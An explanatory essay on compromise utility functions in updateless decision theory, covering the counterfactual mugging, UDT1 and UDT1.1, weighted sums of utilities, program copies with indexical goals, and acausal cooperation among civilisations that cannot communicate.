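# Compromise utility functions among agents in updateless decision theory

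## Updateless decisions and what a compromise utility function is

A compromise utility function is a single utility function that several agents with different goals all maximise, because each expects to get more of what it wants that way than by pursuing its own goal alone. The idea comes from decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and draws on bargaining theory, which studies how parties with different interests divide the gains from a deal. The agents may live in different possible worlds, so that only one of them exists, and they may have no way to talk, sign a contract or punish cheating. They can still reach something like a deal if they follow updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent keeps giving weight to worlds that its observations have ruled out.

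A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. When an agent does not know which outcome an act will bring, it can calculate the act's expected utility by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adding the products. The standard advice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. The probabilities that an agent gives to possible worlds before it has observed anything are its prior. After each observation, an ordinary Bayesian agent rules out the worlds that the observation contradicts, scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one, and uses these updated probabilities to decide. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) does not update. It uses its prior to choose the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation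 the agent might make. It then takes the action that the policy assigns to what it observes.

### The counterfactual mugging

The usual illustration comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices and never lies, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. On heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never see Omega again, and paying changes nothing else in the world you are in.

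Heads calls for no action from you, so there are only two policies to compare.

| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the prior, paying has an expected value of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950. An agent that updates on tails gives heads a probability of zero, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing and prefers not to pay. The dispute is over which probabilities the agent should use to decide.

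Refusing is intuitive because the coin has landed, the $10,000 is out of reach, and there are no further rounds to make up the loss. Nesov observed that a person who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 on refusal, and would then pay, but Omega explains the game only after the toss. A comment on the post considers the other branch, in which Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000 had it not found that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, which involves actually paying when tails comes up.

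A symmetric version makes paying look even better. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would pay either way gains $9,900 whatever the result, while someone who would refuse either way gets nothing.

The two best-known decision theories are causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they are evidence for. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion took place, says that both theories refuse Omega's request when it comes, though beforehand both would have seen the value of agreeing to it. They therefore lack dynamic consistency, which *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defines as the property that a plan is rational to choose in advance exactly when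 it is rational to carry out at each step. UDT has this property because the agent never reopens the choice.

Whether paying is right depends on the prior. Another commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega and nothing to anyone who would pay. Let *p* be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Even after meeting Omega, an updateless agent still gives the No-mega world its prior weight. A strange prior therefore permanently influences the agent's decisions wherever a choice in one world affects the payoff in another.

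### From single outputs to whole policies

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first formalized the rule, about five months after Nesov's puzzle. The name "updateless decision theory" came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. In Dai's formulation, an AI's decision algorithm, S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data, and returns an output Y. A possible world is a program that runs S, and the agent has preferences about how each such program runs. For every possible output, S estimates how the world-programs would run if it returned that output on input X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Worlds that never feed X to S and do not otherwise depend on its answer to X don't affect the comparison, even though their probabilities are not set to zero.

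Dai's version of the mugging swaps heads and tails and starts the agent off with $100. If the agent pays and Omega predicts perfectly, the agent ends with $0 in one world and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 in both, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average. With these amounts, paying is better even if Omega predicts imperfectly, as long as paying raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

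An updateless agent still uses evidence. Another of Dai's examples is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which is higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy over all possible orders of the balls is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian would give the same numbers. The two approaches differ only where an agent's action after one observation affects the outcome in a world where it observes something else.

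The 2009 rule, which now goes by the name UDT1, had a flaw. It picks one output for one input and relies on the likeness between copies of the agent to bring the rest of the plan into line. Suppose that one program runs in two rooms, with the input 1 in the first room and 2 in the second. Each copy prints A or B, and each earns $10 if the letters differ. Neither letter is better than the other taken alone, and two copies that reason identically may well print the same one. Dai's repair, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), was to choose the whole plan at once. The amended rule is UDT1.1. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives an exact statement of it, which comes to four steps:

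1. List the policies, that is, the possible ways of assigning an output to every input.
2. Score each policy over all the worlds. The score of a policy *f* is EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E). Here E is a full description of how every world runs, M(*f*, E) is the probability of that description if the agent follows *f*, and U(E) is its utility. The sum runs over all such descriptions.
3. Keep the policy with the highest score. No observation has entered the calculation so far.
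4. Take the input that has actually arrived, look up its output in that policy, and return it.

For the two rooms, the list has four policies. The two that print the same letter in both rooms earn nothing, and the two that print different letters earn $20 each. Because the copies run the same program, they break the tie between the $20 policies in the same way, and each then prints the letter that the chosen policy assigns to its own room.

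In McAllister's formula, U applies to all the worlds together, so an agent may care about one world in a way that depends on what happens in another. Dai pointed out that without such dependence, the agent's preferences split into a probability for each world and a utility function for what happens inside it. A policy's score is then the sum, over worlds, of prior probability times utility, as in the mugging.

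UDT1.1 is better read as a definition of the best policy than as a method for computing it. With two actions and a hundred possible observations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, more than 10³⁰. Dai also left the function M, the "mathematical intuition" that estimates what would follow from each choice, as an open problem. Neither difficulty arises in worlds small enough to write out in full.

### Adding utility functions together

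In the mugging, the agent that pays is also the agent that would have profited. Suppose instead that the roles belong to different agents. A lives in the tails world, B lives in the heads world, and each cares only about its own money. Omega asks whichever of them exists for $100, and gives it $10,000 if the other, in the other world, would have paid. If both are payers, each finishes $9,900 ahead in its own world, which is worth $4,950 by a prior of one half. If both refuse, each gets nothing. But A's payment costs A an expected $50 and brings only B a benefit, an expected $5,000. So if A takes B's policy as fixed and maximises its own utility function, it refuses, and B refuses for the same reason. If both maximise the sum of the two utility functions instead, both pay, because each payment adds an expected $4,950 to the total. Each then does better by its own utility function than if both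 had refused.

That sum is a simple compromise utility function. In general, for agents with utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on up to Uₙ, it has the form

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where the positive number wᵢ is the weight of agent *i*. Not every choice of weights produces a compromise that everyone would join. Each agent has to expect more from maximising U than it would get if there were no compromise at all, a fallback that bargaining theorists call the disagreement point.

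One reason to use a weighted sum as the compromise utility function is that maximising it gives a Pareto-optimal outcome, provided all the weights are positive. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. The outcome that maximises the sum meets this condition because any alternative that gave one agent more utility and no agent less would have a higher sum.

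The example with A and B ran smoothly because both counted in dollars. Utility in general has no such common unit. A utility function records how one agent ranks outcomes and gambles over outcomes, and many sets of numbers record the same ranking. Say that an agent gives three outcomes the utilities 0, 1 and 4. It is then indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the best and otherwise the worst. Double the numbers to 0, 2 and 8 and it is still indifferent at one in four. No choice that the agent could make on its own would reveal which set it "really" uses. Put two agents into one sum, though, and the doubling matters:

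| | Utility for A | Utility for B | Sum | Sum after doubling B's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Option Y | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The plain sum favours X, but doubling B's utility function makes it favour Y, even though B's preferences have not changed. Pareto optimality cannot decide between the two options because both are Pareto optimal, since moving from X to Y helps B and hurts A. It would only exclude a third option worth, say, 1 to each. The instruction to maximise the sum is therefore incomplete until someone fixes the units. Fixing the units is equivalent to choosing the weights, because doubling B's utility function has the same effect as doubling B's weight. There are several methods for choosing them, and they can give different answers.

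### Three quantities called weight

Discussions of these compromises use the word "weight" for three different quantities that are easy to confuse. A type is a class of agents that share the same values and situation. If someone says that type A has weight 0.9 and type B has weight 0.1, they could mean any of the three.

The numbers may mean three things, and only the third makes them weights in the sense of the formula above. First, they may be probabilities that a world is real. For example, there might be one world with only A in it and another with only B, with a prior probability of 0.9 for the first. Second, they may be population shares. One large world then certainly contains both types, and nine in ten agents belong to A. Third, they may be the multipliers in the sum. A unit of A's utility then counts nine times as much as a unit of B's, and the numbers don't indicate which agents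 exist or how many there are.

Population shares affect the outcome separately from the multipliers, because they change how much of each good the joint policy can produce. If nine in ten agents are of type A, then nine in ten of the agents carrying out the policy are too. The head count alone does not determine whether the larger group should also get a larger multiplier.

Probabilities and multipliers are harder to distinguish, because the calculation multiplies them together. If A exists only in a world of probability 0.8 and has multiplier 1, it has the same influence on the joint policy as it would with probability 0.4 and multiplier 2. The prior can therefore be read as something other than belief. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai described four accounts of the numbers an agent attaches to possible worlds. On the first, only one world is real, and the numbers are beliefs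 about which one it is. On the second, all the worlds are real, and the numbers are beliefs about which one the agent is in. On the third, some worlds are more real than others. On the fourth, all possible worlds are real, and the numbers measure how much the agent cares about each.

Dai leaned towards the fourth reading. A prior is supposed to express total ignorance, but every way of writing one down includes some information. Even the universal distribution, which treats the world as the output of a computer fed with random input, depends on the choice of computer. This arbitrariness is less of a problem if the prior represents how much an agent cares about each world, since people may care about what they like. A commenter objected that this would let an agent care only about the worlds where everything goes its way. The reply in the thread was that hardly anyone cares like that. For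 example, someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets. That seems right about people, but it describes what they care about without giving them a reason to care about it. *What does probability really mean*, a 2022 post, reported that many on the forum seemed to prefer this reading, but expressed reservations about it.

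How the prior is interpreted matters for a compromise. If the prior is a belief, two agents with different priors disagree about facts, and at least one of them may be mistaken. If it is a measure of caring, they want different things, and the difference is another thing to bargain over.

Any particular case then depends on three questions. How do the agents identify each other, when some of them may exist only in worlds the others will never see? How do they combine their goals, given that their utilities share no unit? And how does the prior affect the result, if an agent that is improbable, or that the others care little about, has less to offer them?

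## Two copies of one program that will want different things

Agents can identify each other most easily when they are copies of one program, because each can find out what the other would do by working out what it would do in the other's place. *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions* (Joar Skalse, 2018) claims that such copies can still have different goals, which would give them something to compromise over. Skalse counts an agent as optimising a utility function if the agent pushes its environment towards states to which that function gives higher numbers. If two copies of a program with a goal like "gain resources" share an environment, each pushes towards a state in which it holds the resources itself, so by this definition they are optimising different utility functions.

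Robert Miles, commenting on the post, traced the conflict to words like "I" and "me". The instruction "maximise the resources that I have control over" doesn't assign a number to any state of the world until someone specifies which agent is running it. Another commenter, Vaniver, imagined two clones, Alice and Bob, who fight over dollars because each wants them in a different wallet. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the human example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but back different countries because they live in different places. Preferences like these, which refer to whoever has them, are called indexical.

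### Choosing before knowing which copy one is

A commenter on Skalse's post, cousin_it, replied that the conflict could arise only if the agents weren't very smart. A very smart agent would modify itself at startup, before observing anything. It would adopt a weighted sum of the selfish utilities of all the copies, and the weight of each copy would be the agent's prior chance of being that copy. With two copies, A and B, and a chance *p* of being A, the compromise utility function is

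U = *p*U_A + (1 − *p*)U_B.

The weights are therefore probabilities, but *p* is the chance of being A rather than the chance that A exists, since both copies may be certain to exist.

Suppose that A can give up 4 units of its own utility to give B 10, and that B has no choice to make. Each copy cares only about what happens to itself. Before it knows which copy it is, the program can compare the policy of giving if it turns out to be A with the policy of refusing. If *p* is the probability that it is A, refusing has an expected utility of 0 and giving has an expected utility of −4*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 14*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

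| Chance of being A | Value of paying | Best choice for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 + 5 = 3 | Pay |
| 0.8 | −3.2 + 2 = −1.2 | Refuse |
| 1 (after updating on being A) | −4 | Refuse |

Now suppose A learns that it is A. If it updates and is still selfish, it refuses, because it would lose 4 and gain nothing. If it is updateless and its prior was 0.5, it pays, for the same reason it would pay in the counterfactual mugging. With a prior of 0.8, it refuses whether it updates or not.

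A comment under Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* makes a similar point about a person who is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist would want that copy to choose the two units. Afterwards, the copy will take the one unit if it is still an egoist. The egoist therefore has a reason to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

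The program expects to gain from this arrangement before it knows which copy it is, but A ends up 4 worse off than it would have been with no compromise. Suppose B can also pay 4 to give A 10. With equal chances, both copies pay and each finishes 6 ahead. With a 0.8 chance of being A, B's payment is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, while A's is still worth −1.2. The best policy is then for B to pay and A to refuse, which leaves A 10 ahead and B 4 behind. B would not have agreed to that if the two had negotiated after learning which copy each was.

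Chris van Merwijk raised three more practical objections to cousin_it's reply. First, an agent may need an external device to reprogram itself, so it would have to process observations before it could change. Second, it may not know that it has copies. Third, many plausible designs would need large changes to take on a new goal, just as two human sociopaths could not start caring about the average of their interests without very different brains. Cousin_it answered that he was mostly talking about idealised UDT agents. An agent that is updateless from the start needs no rewriting, which removes the first objection, but it still has to include the copies in its prior.

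### Where the chance of being A comes from

If both copies certainly exist and nothing tells them apart beforehand, 0.5 is the natural prior. A prior of 0.8 makes sense if only one copy ever runs. For example, a random device might start the program as A with probability 0.8 and as B otherwise, with a reliable predictor giving 10 to B if A would have paid 4. This is the counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes and an unfair coin, and the same formula applies.

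A prior is harder to find when the number of copies varies. Armstrong discusses a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates one copy in the first room on heads, or one copy in each of two rooms on tails. Two well-known rules give different chances of being in the first room. The self-sampling assumption keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and divides it equally between the two copies in that world, so the chance is 3/4. The self-indication assumption treats the three possible observers as equally likely, so the chance is 2/3.

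Let A be the copy in the first room and B the copy that exists only on tails. The threshold of 5/7 falls between 2/3 and 3/4. A should therefore pay under self-indication, where paying is worth about 0.67, but not under self-sampling, where it is worth −0.5.

Armstrong proposes dropping such probabilities and asking how the copies value one another. If the program cares about total welfare, A's payment changes it by −4 on heads and +6 on tails, an expected gain of 1, so A should pay. If it cares about average welfare, the changes are −4 and +3, an expected loss of 0.5, so A should refuse. On this view, the "prior of being each copy" in cousin_it's formula is partly a choice about whom to care about and how much. That conclusion seems hard to avoid here, since everyone agrees about the coin and who exists on each result.

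### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device in the 1950s to explain what it means to judge a society morally. His impartial observer ranks societies as if equally likely to be anyone in them, with that person's circumstances and tastes. In a society of *n* people, the observer has a 1/*n* chance of getting each person's utility, so the best society is the one with the highest average utility. (His aggregation theorem reaches a weighted sum by a different route.)

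For A and B, the observer agrees with the program with a prior of 0.5 that paying is worth 3. But the observer would still favour paying if the program's prior of being A were 0.8, because Harsanyi's idea of impartiality includes equal chances. The program uses whatever prior it has, so if it was always likely to be A, the compromise favours A, and nothing in the argument makes that unfair.

Harsanyi's observer also has to compare one person's utility with another's, which is hard because people's tastes differ and utility has no natural unit. Copies mostly avoid this problem because the same code evaluates "what I get" for both of them. Before the program knows which copy it is, it therefore already has a single scale for gambles over its own future.

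Harsanyi and updateless decision theory give different reasons why someone who knows who they are should act as if they didn't. Harsanyi argues on moral grounds that this is how to judge without favouring oneself. The updateless argument is based only on the program's interests as seen from its prior. Under either argument, once A knows that it is A, it gets nothing in return for the 4 units.

### When the copies have to act differently

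Two copies of an updateless program can carry out their compromise without exchanging messages, because each works out the same policy and follows its own part. In the example with A and B, even UDT1, the early rule that picks one output for one input, finds the best policy. On the input "you are A", it compares paying with refusing and finds the difference of 10 − 14*p*. It also succeeds when both copies can pay, because the value of one payment does not depend on whether the other copy pays. UDT1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once, is needed when the value of an action on one input depends on the action taken on another.

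Two games in the discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* distinguish between the rules. In each game, two players are in separate rooms, and each room has two numbered buttons.

- In one game, both players win $100 if both press button 1 and $200 if both press button 2. They get nothing if they press different buttons. UDT1 can solve this, since the players have the same input and it can compare what happens if everyone with that input presses 1 with what happens if everyone presses 2.
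- In the other game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Both players win $500 if both obey and $100 if only one obeys. They get nothing if neither does.

The second game looks easier for a person, but UDT1 can get stuck on it. A UDT1 player told to press 1 looks for a proof of something like "if everyone who is told to press 1 obeys, we each win $500". No such proof is available, because the other player may have been told to press 2. UDT1.1 compares plans that cover both instructions, and the plan "press whichever button you are told to" wins $500 every time. If each instruction is an independent fair coin toss, the plan "always press 1" wins $175 on average.

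Another participant doubted that UDT1 would fail, since obeying looks better unless a player thinks that its obedience makes its copy less likely to obey. The inventor of the games replied that he had in mind a version of UDT that relies on proofs, and accepted that the difference might be less clear if the agent used probabilities. But UDT1 can also choose badly when it uses probabilities. In an example from LessWrong's entry on UDT, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on the other result. If UDT1 treats its two choices as independent and thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it would have chosen $10 on the other result, it chooses $10. UDT1.1 always chooses $20.

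The players in the button games share their payoffs. A and B begin with opposed interests, but adopting the weighted sum gives them the same utility function. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that when all players have the same utility function, everyone following UDT is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that it gives them all the highest expected utility they could have. The players need not share code for this argument to apply, as long as they are rational enough and have the same utility function. A commenter objected that a player's part in the best plan may not be its best move if the others are doing something else. The post's author agreed that a player is at most justified in assuming that the others follow UDT, and admitted to being very unsure about the idea.

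The argument leaves out the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A and B face this dilemma when each can give up 4 so that the other gains 10, and each knows which of the two it is. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz lists the dilemma between twins among the cases where, on the standard view, it would be better to be irrational. The weighted sum removes the dilemma by giving both players the same goal. The remaining question is whether they have a reason to adopt that goal.

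### Programs that differ by one line

Suppose the two programs are identical except that one has an extra line. If that line is a comment, both still return the same outputs and the reasoning still holds, but a test that compared the two texts would fail to match them. Looser tests of the text have their own problems. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the host, Daniel Filan, recalled a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants looked for a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you", cooperated if they found it, and otherwise defected. Filan thought this didn't quite make sense on reflection, but could be better than nothing for a program without much computing power to analyse its opponent. If the extra line sometimes changes the program's choice, the two agents' choices are only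 correlated, and what matters is how strongly.

The line could also be the goal itself, with "my utility" replaced by "A's utility" in one program and "B's utility" in the other. A then knows whose utility it is maximising before it observes anything. It assigns no prior probability to being B, so B's utility gets no weight. The compromise function is just U_A, and A refuses to pay. Being updateless does not help, because A did not learn its goal from an observation.

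This is one of three designs for a selfish agent that Dai described in *Where do selfish values come from?* Its utility function never changes and contains a detailed description of the agent. In the second design, the utility function depends only on the agent's own perceptions. In the third, the agent starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. Dai thought only the design with the fixed description was reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent would have no reason to change how it decides. Agents with the other two designs refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, so they would want to rewrite themselves.

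Dai did not think that the fixed design applied to humans, because people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. Someone whose values had become selfish through experience might freeze them as they are. They might instead regard the change as a mistake and return to their earlier values, but if they returned to the values they had before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish at all. Dai did not know which to recommend. His 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* still listed indexical values as an open problem, because UDT deals with them only by assuming that the agent has none. A commenter replied that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that failing to do so is irrational, like valuing a reward differently as it gets closer. That argument is persuasive for a program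 that has yet to learn which copy it is, but it gives no selfish reason to care about copies to an A that already knows and made no commitment.

The weighted sum therefore needs the unusual case in which a goal refers to whoever has it and the program starts out not knowing who that is. Vladimir Nesov, who posed the counterfactual mugging, has argued that relying on identical code is the wrong way to coordinate even instances of one agent, because they may have different amounts of computing power or be working on different problems, so their decision processes will not match exactly. He suggested that they share a fixed definition of their values and otherwise coordinate as unrelated agents would. Someone replied that it was unclear how we know unrelated agents can cooperate so widely, and Nesov himself said he was very confused about the problem.

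If agents with different values coordinate as unrelated agents would, each needs its own reason to take part. A and B could still agree to each give up 4 so that the other gains 10, since each would end up 6 ahead. But if only A can do this, A has no reason to agree, because B has nothing to offer in return.

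## Ten civilisations that cannot meet

A thought experiment from online discussions of decision theory suggests that civilisations could have a reason to compromise even if their planets are too far apart to exchange signals, so that none can pay, threaten or observe another. In it, humanity has worked out its own utility function and the plan that maximises it. Humanity has also run rough simulations of how alien societies develop, and has found that a society this advanced is equally likely to end up with any of ten utility functions, one of which is humanity's.

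Suppose there are ten civilisations, each with its own planet and its own utility function. To each civilisation, a planet is worth 10 if its inhabitants follow that civilisation's best plan, 1 if they follow the best plan of any other civilisation, and 3 if they follow a compromise plan. Each civilisation adds up the scores of all ten planets, including the nine it will never see.

| What happens | From one's own planet | From the other nine | Total |
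|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own plan | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Everyone compromises | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Everyone else compromises, but one does not | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| One compromises alone | 3 | 9 | 12 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Whatever the others do, a civilisation that switches to the compromise loses 7 on its own planet and gives 2 to each of the other nine. If everyone switches, each civilisation loses 7 and gains 18, so its total rises from 19 to 30. The argument for compromise does not depend on having exactly one planet of each type. If each of the other nine planets had a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values, humanity would expect 27.1 when everyone is selfish, which is still less than the 30 from compromise.

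Compromise can be worthwhile even if the civilisations are not altruistic and do not care about all planets equally. Several people who discussed the case thought its altruism absurd, because evolution seems unlikely to produce a species that cares as much about an invisible planet as about its own. But a civilisation that wanted as many paperclips as possible throughout the universe would also qualify. If each civilisation values a distant planet at a fraction *d* of its own, each loses 7 and gains 18*d* from universal compromise, so compromise is worthwhile when *d* is above 7/18, or about 0.39. A civilisation that cares only about its own planet has nothing to gain, since nobody elsewhere can do anything for it.

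The compromise plan doesn't have to give each civilisation three tenths of its maximum. That would be a remarkable coincidence, given all the utility functions that a civilisation might have. With *n* types and one planet each, selfish plans give each civilisation *n* + 9, so a compromise is better if it is worth more than 1 + 9/*n* per planet. That is 1.9 for ten types and 1.09 for a hundred. Having more types makes a common plan harder to find, but the plan also doesn't have to be as good.

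Sometimes no plan meets this condition. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel, and any steel they use for the other's goal is lost to their own. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For example, the citizens of one society can be both happy and virtuous.

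### Deciding alike without contact

Each civilisation would rather have all ten compromise than none, but it would do best if it alone refused. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that sufficiently similar reasoners should disregard that last possibility, because agents who reason alike will probably choose alike. He used the term superrationality for cooperating on this basis, without communication or enforcement.

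Oesterheld illustrates the idea with a game for 20 people who cannot communicate. Each can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or take $5. Taking the money is better for a player whatever the others do, but each player gets $5 if everyone takes it and $38 if everyone gives. If the players are exact copies in identical circumstances, they will all choose the same way, so those are the only two possible results. If they are merely similar, a player who gives still has some evidence that the others will give too. People don't find this obvious, and when Hofstadter tried a game of this kind on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected, which is the equivalent of taking the $5.

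Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its acts cause. The civilisations have no influence on each other, so each should pursue its own interest and has no reason to compromise. Oesterheld acknowledges that most philosophers seem to favour this theory. Under several other theories, including evidential and updateless decision theory, a civilisation can take into account that others may be working through the same problem in the same way.

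Under the other theories, whether compromise is worthwhile depends on how similar the civilisations are. Suppose that humanity's compromising raises each other civilisation's probability of compromising by *c*. Humanity loses 7 and expects to gain 9 × 2*c*, so compromise is worthwhile when *c* is above 7/18, or about 0.39. If the others would compromise with probability 0.7 when humanity does and 0.3 when it doesn't, then *c* is 0.4, and compromise is only just worthwhile. In the game for 20 people, the threshold is 5/38, or about 0.13.

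A figure of 0.39 is high for alien civilisations. Oesterheld answers that the universe is probably so large that weak correlations are enough. If one agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, ten million more of them will cooperate on average. Suppose the ten-civilisation case has 100 planets of each type, and humanity's choice to compromise raises the probability that each other civilisation does so by the same *c*. By compromising, humanity loses 7 on Earth and an expected 693*c* on the 99 other planets that share its values, but gains an expected 1,800*c* on the remaining 900. Compromising is worthwhile if *c* is above about 0.006.

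That result depends heavily on *c* being the same for everyone, but the civilisations that share humanity's values may also reason most like humans. If those 99 always choose as humanity does, compromising loses 700 in total and gains 1,800*c*, so the threshold is 0.39 again, and adding more planets doesn't lower it. In a large universe, then, the case for compromise depends mainly on how closely humanity's choice matches those of strangers compared with those of civilisations that share its values.

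Oesterheld thinks that agents with different values can still reason alike, because a decision theory describes how to pursue goals and is compatible with almost any of them. He imagines the same game played by sadists, with hours of torture as the prize. If they reason alike, they too should cooperate, which would harm everyone else. This makes it plausible that some strangers reason as humans do, but it doesn't show how similar their reasoning is.

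A player who already knows what the others will do loses this reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts people's answers almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now provides hardly any further evidence about theirs, so taking the $5 is better. If everyone hears something similar, nearly everyone defects. Updateless players avoid this result because they follow the policy that looked best before the postal worker spoke. Humanity should be careful with its simulations for the same reason, since one detailed enough to show whether the aliens compromise would remove humanity's reason to compromise, unless humanity is updateless. A rough simulation that shows only how common each utility function is does no damage.

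### Why everyone needs the same weights

Oesterheld proposes that each civilisation maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions instead of its own. Let the ten weights add up to 1. A planet that follows the plan of a type with weight *w* adds 10*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 9*w*, to the sum, while a planet that follows the compromise plan adds 3. The compromise plan is therefore best only if every weight is below 2/9. With equal weights of 1/10, each selfish plan adds only 1.9.

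If one civilisation is tempted to use a sum that favours itself, others that reason alike will be tempted too. If each gives its own utility function a weight of 0.25 and divides the rest equally among the others, each calculates that its own plan is worth 3.25, and all ten end up with 19 again. Oesterheld makes the same point with a player called Dennis, who would like everyone except himself to cooperate. The same reasoning would lead another player, Dana, to make an exception for Dana.

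Weights that favour oneself but stay below 2/9 do no harm here, because each civilisation has so few plans to choose from. With more options, such weights can lead civilisations to miss opportunities. Suppose A and B each give their own utility 60% of the weight and the other's 40%, and each can either take 10 or give the other 12. Each compares 0.6 × 10 = 6 with 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 and takes the 10. With equal weights, both would have given, and each would have received 12.

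The waste occurs because A and B use different exchange rates. A gives up a unit of its own utility only if B gets at least 1.5 units, and B gives up a unit only if A gets at least 1.5. When a pair of opportunities falls between the two rates, as this one does, they miss a trade that both would welcome. Once they use the same rate, no such trades are left. Oesterheld was moderately confident that every compromise with biased weights leaves someone worse off than necessary, but he had no proof. The example of the ten civilisations shows that the claim requires at least that agents have enough options.

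Everyone should use the same set of weights, but those weights don't have to be equal. If A and B both gave A's utility twice the weight of B's, A would take its 10 and B would give A 12, leaving A with 22 and B with nothing. This is Pareto-optimal, but B would do better without a compromise, so B has no reason to join.

Equal weights can also give a type reason to refuse the compromise if it is much more common than the others. Let *q* be the share of civilisations that belong to the common type. If everyone is selfish, the average planet is worth 1 + 9*q* to that type. Universal compromise gives it only 3 per planet, so it is worse off compromising if *q* is above 2/9. The formula is the same as the one for weights, but here *q* is a share of civilisations.

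Suppose that one type has 30% of the planets and the other nine types divide the rest equally. The common type gets 3.7 per planet if everyone is selfish, so it will not accept the 3 it would get if everyone compromised. The others could let it have its own plan on a fraction *x* of all planets, with the compromise on the rest. The common type then gets 3 + 7*x* per planet, so *x* must be at least 0.1. When *x* is 0.1, each of the other types gets 2.8 per planet, against 1.7 if everyone were selfish. Each civilisation of the common type could achieve this by following its own plan with probability one third and compromising otherwise, while all the other types compromise. Since scores add up across planets, it does little harm if slightly more or fewer of them follow their own plan.

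The weighted sum alone does not determine this division. If the common type's weight is below 2/9, the compromise is best on every planet. If it is above 2/9, the common type's plan is best on every planet, which leaves the others with only 1. At exactly 2/9 the two plans tie, and the civilisations need another rule to decide how many planets follow each. Any value of *x* between 0.1 and 0.65 makes everyone better off than selfish plans would, which leaves a wide range to bargain over.

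### Helping those who cannot help back

Superrational cooperation, unlike ordinary exchange, doesn't require the person who receives help to be the one who repays it. Oesterheld describes six people in a circle, each of whom can either give the next person $5 or take $2 for themselves. Nobody can repay the person who helps them. But if all six reason alike, they make the same choice, so each ends up with $5 if they give and $2 if they don't.

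Cooperation is harder if the people stand in a line, because nobody can help the first. In a long line where people don't know their positions, giving still makes sense, since each person probably has someone behind them who faces the same choice. If they do know their positions, the first person has no reason to give. The second can work this out, so they expect nothing from the first and have no reason to give either. The same reasoning applies to each person down the line.

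Updateless players can keep cooperating even when they know their positions. If there are ten players and the prior makes every position equally likely, the policy "give unless you are last" pays $4.70 on average, while always taking the money pays $2. The first player follows the policy and gets nothing, like the copy in the previous section that gives up 4 units and receives none.

Oesterheld would deny this generosity to agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all. Excluding them makes it more likely that other superrational agents will do the same, but superrational agents lose nothing, because the exclusion never applies to them. Excluding weaker civilisations is riskier, because a civilisation that does so has reason to expect that stronger ones will exclude it.

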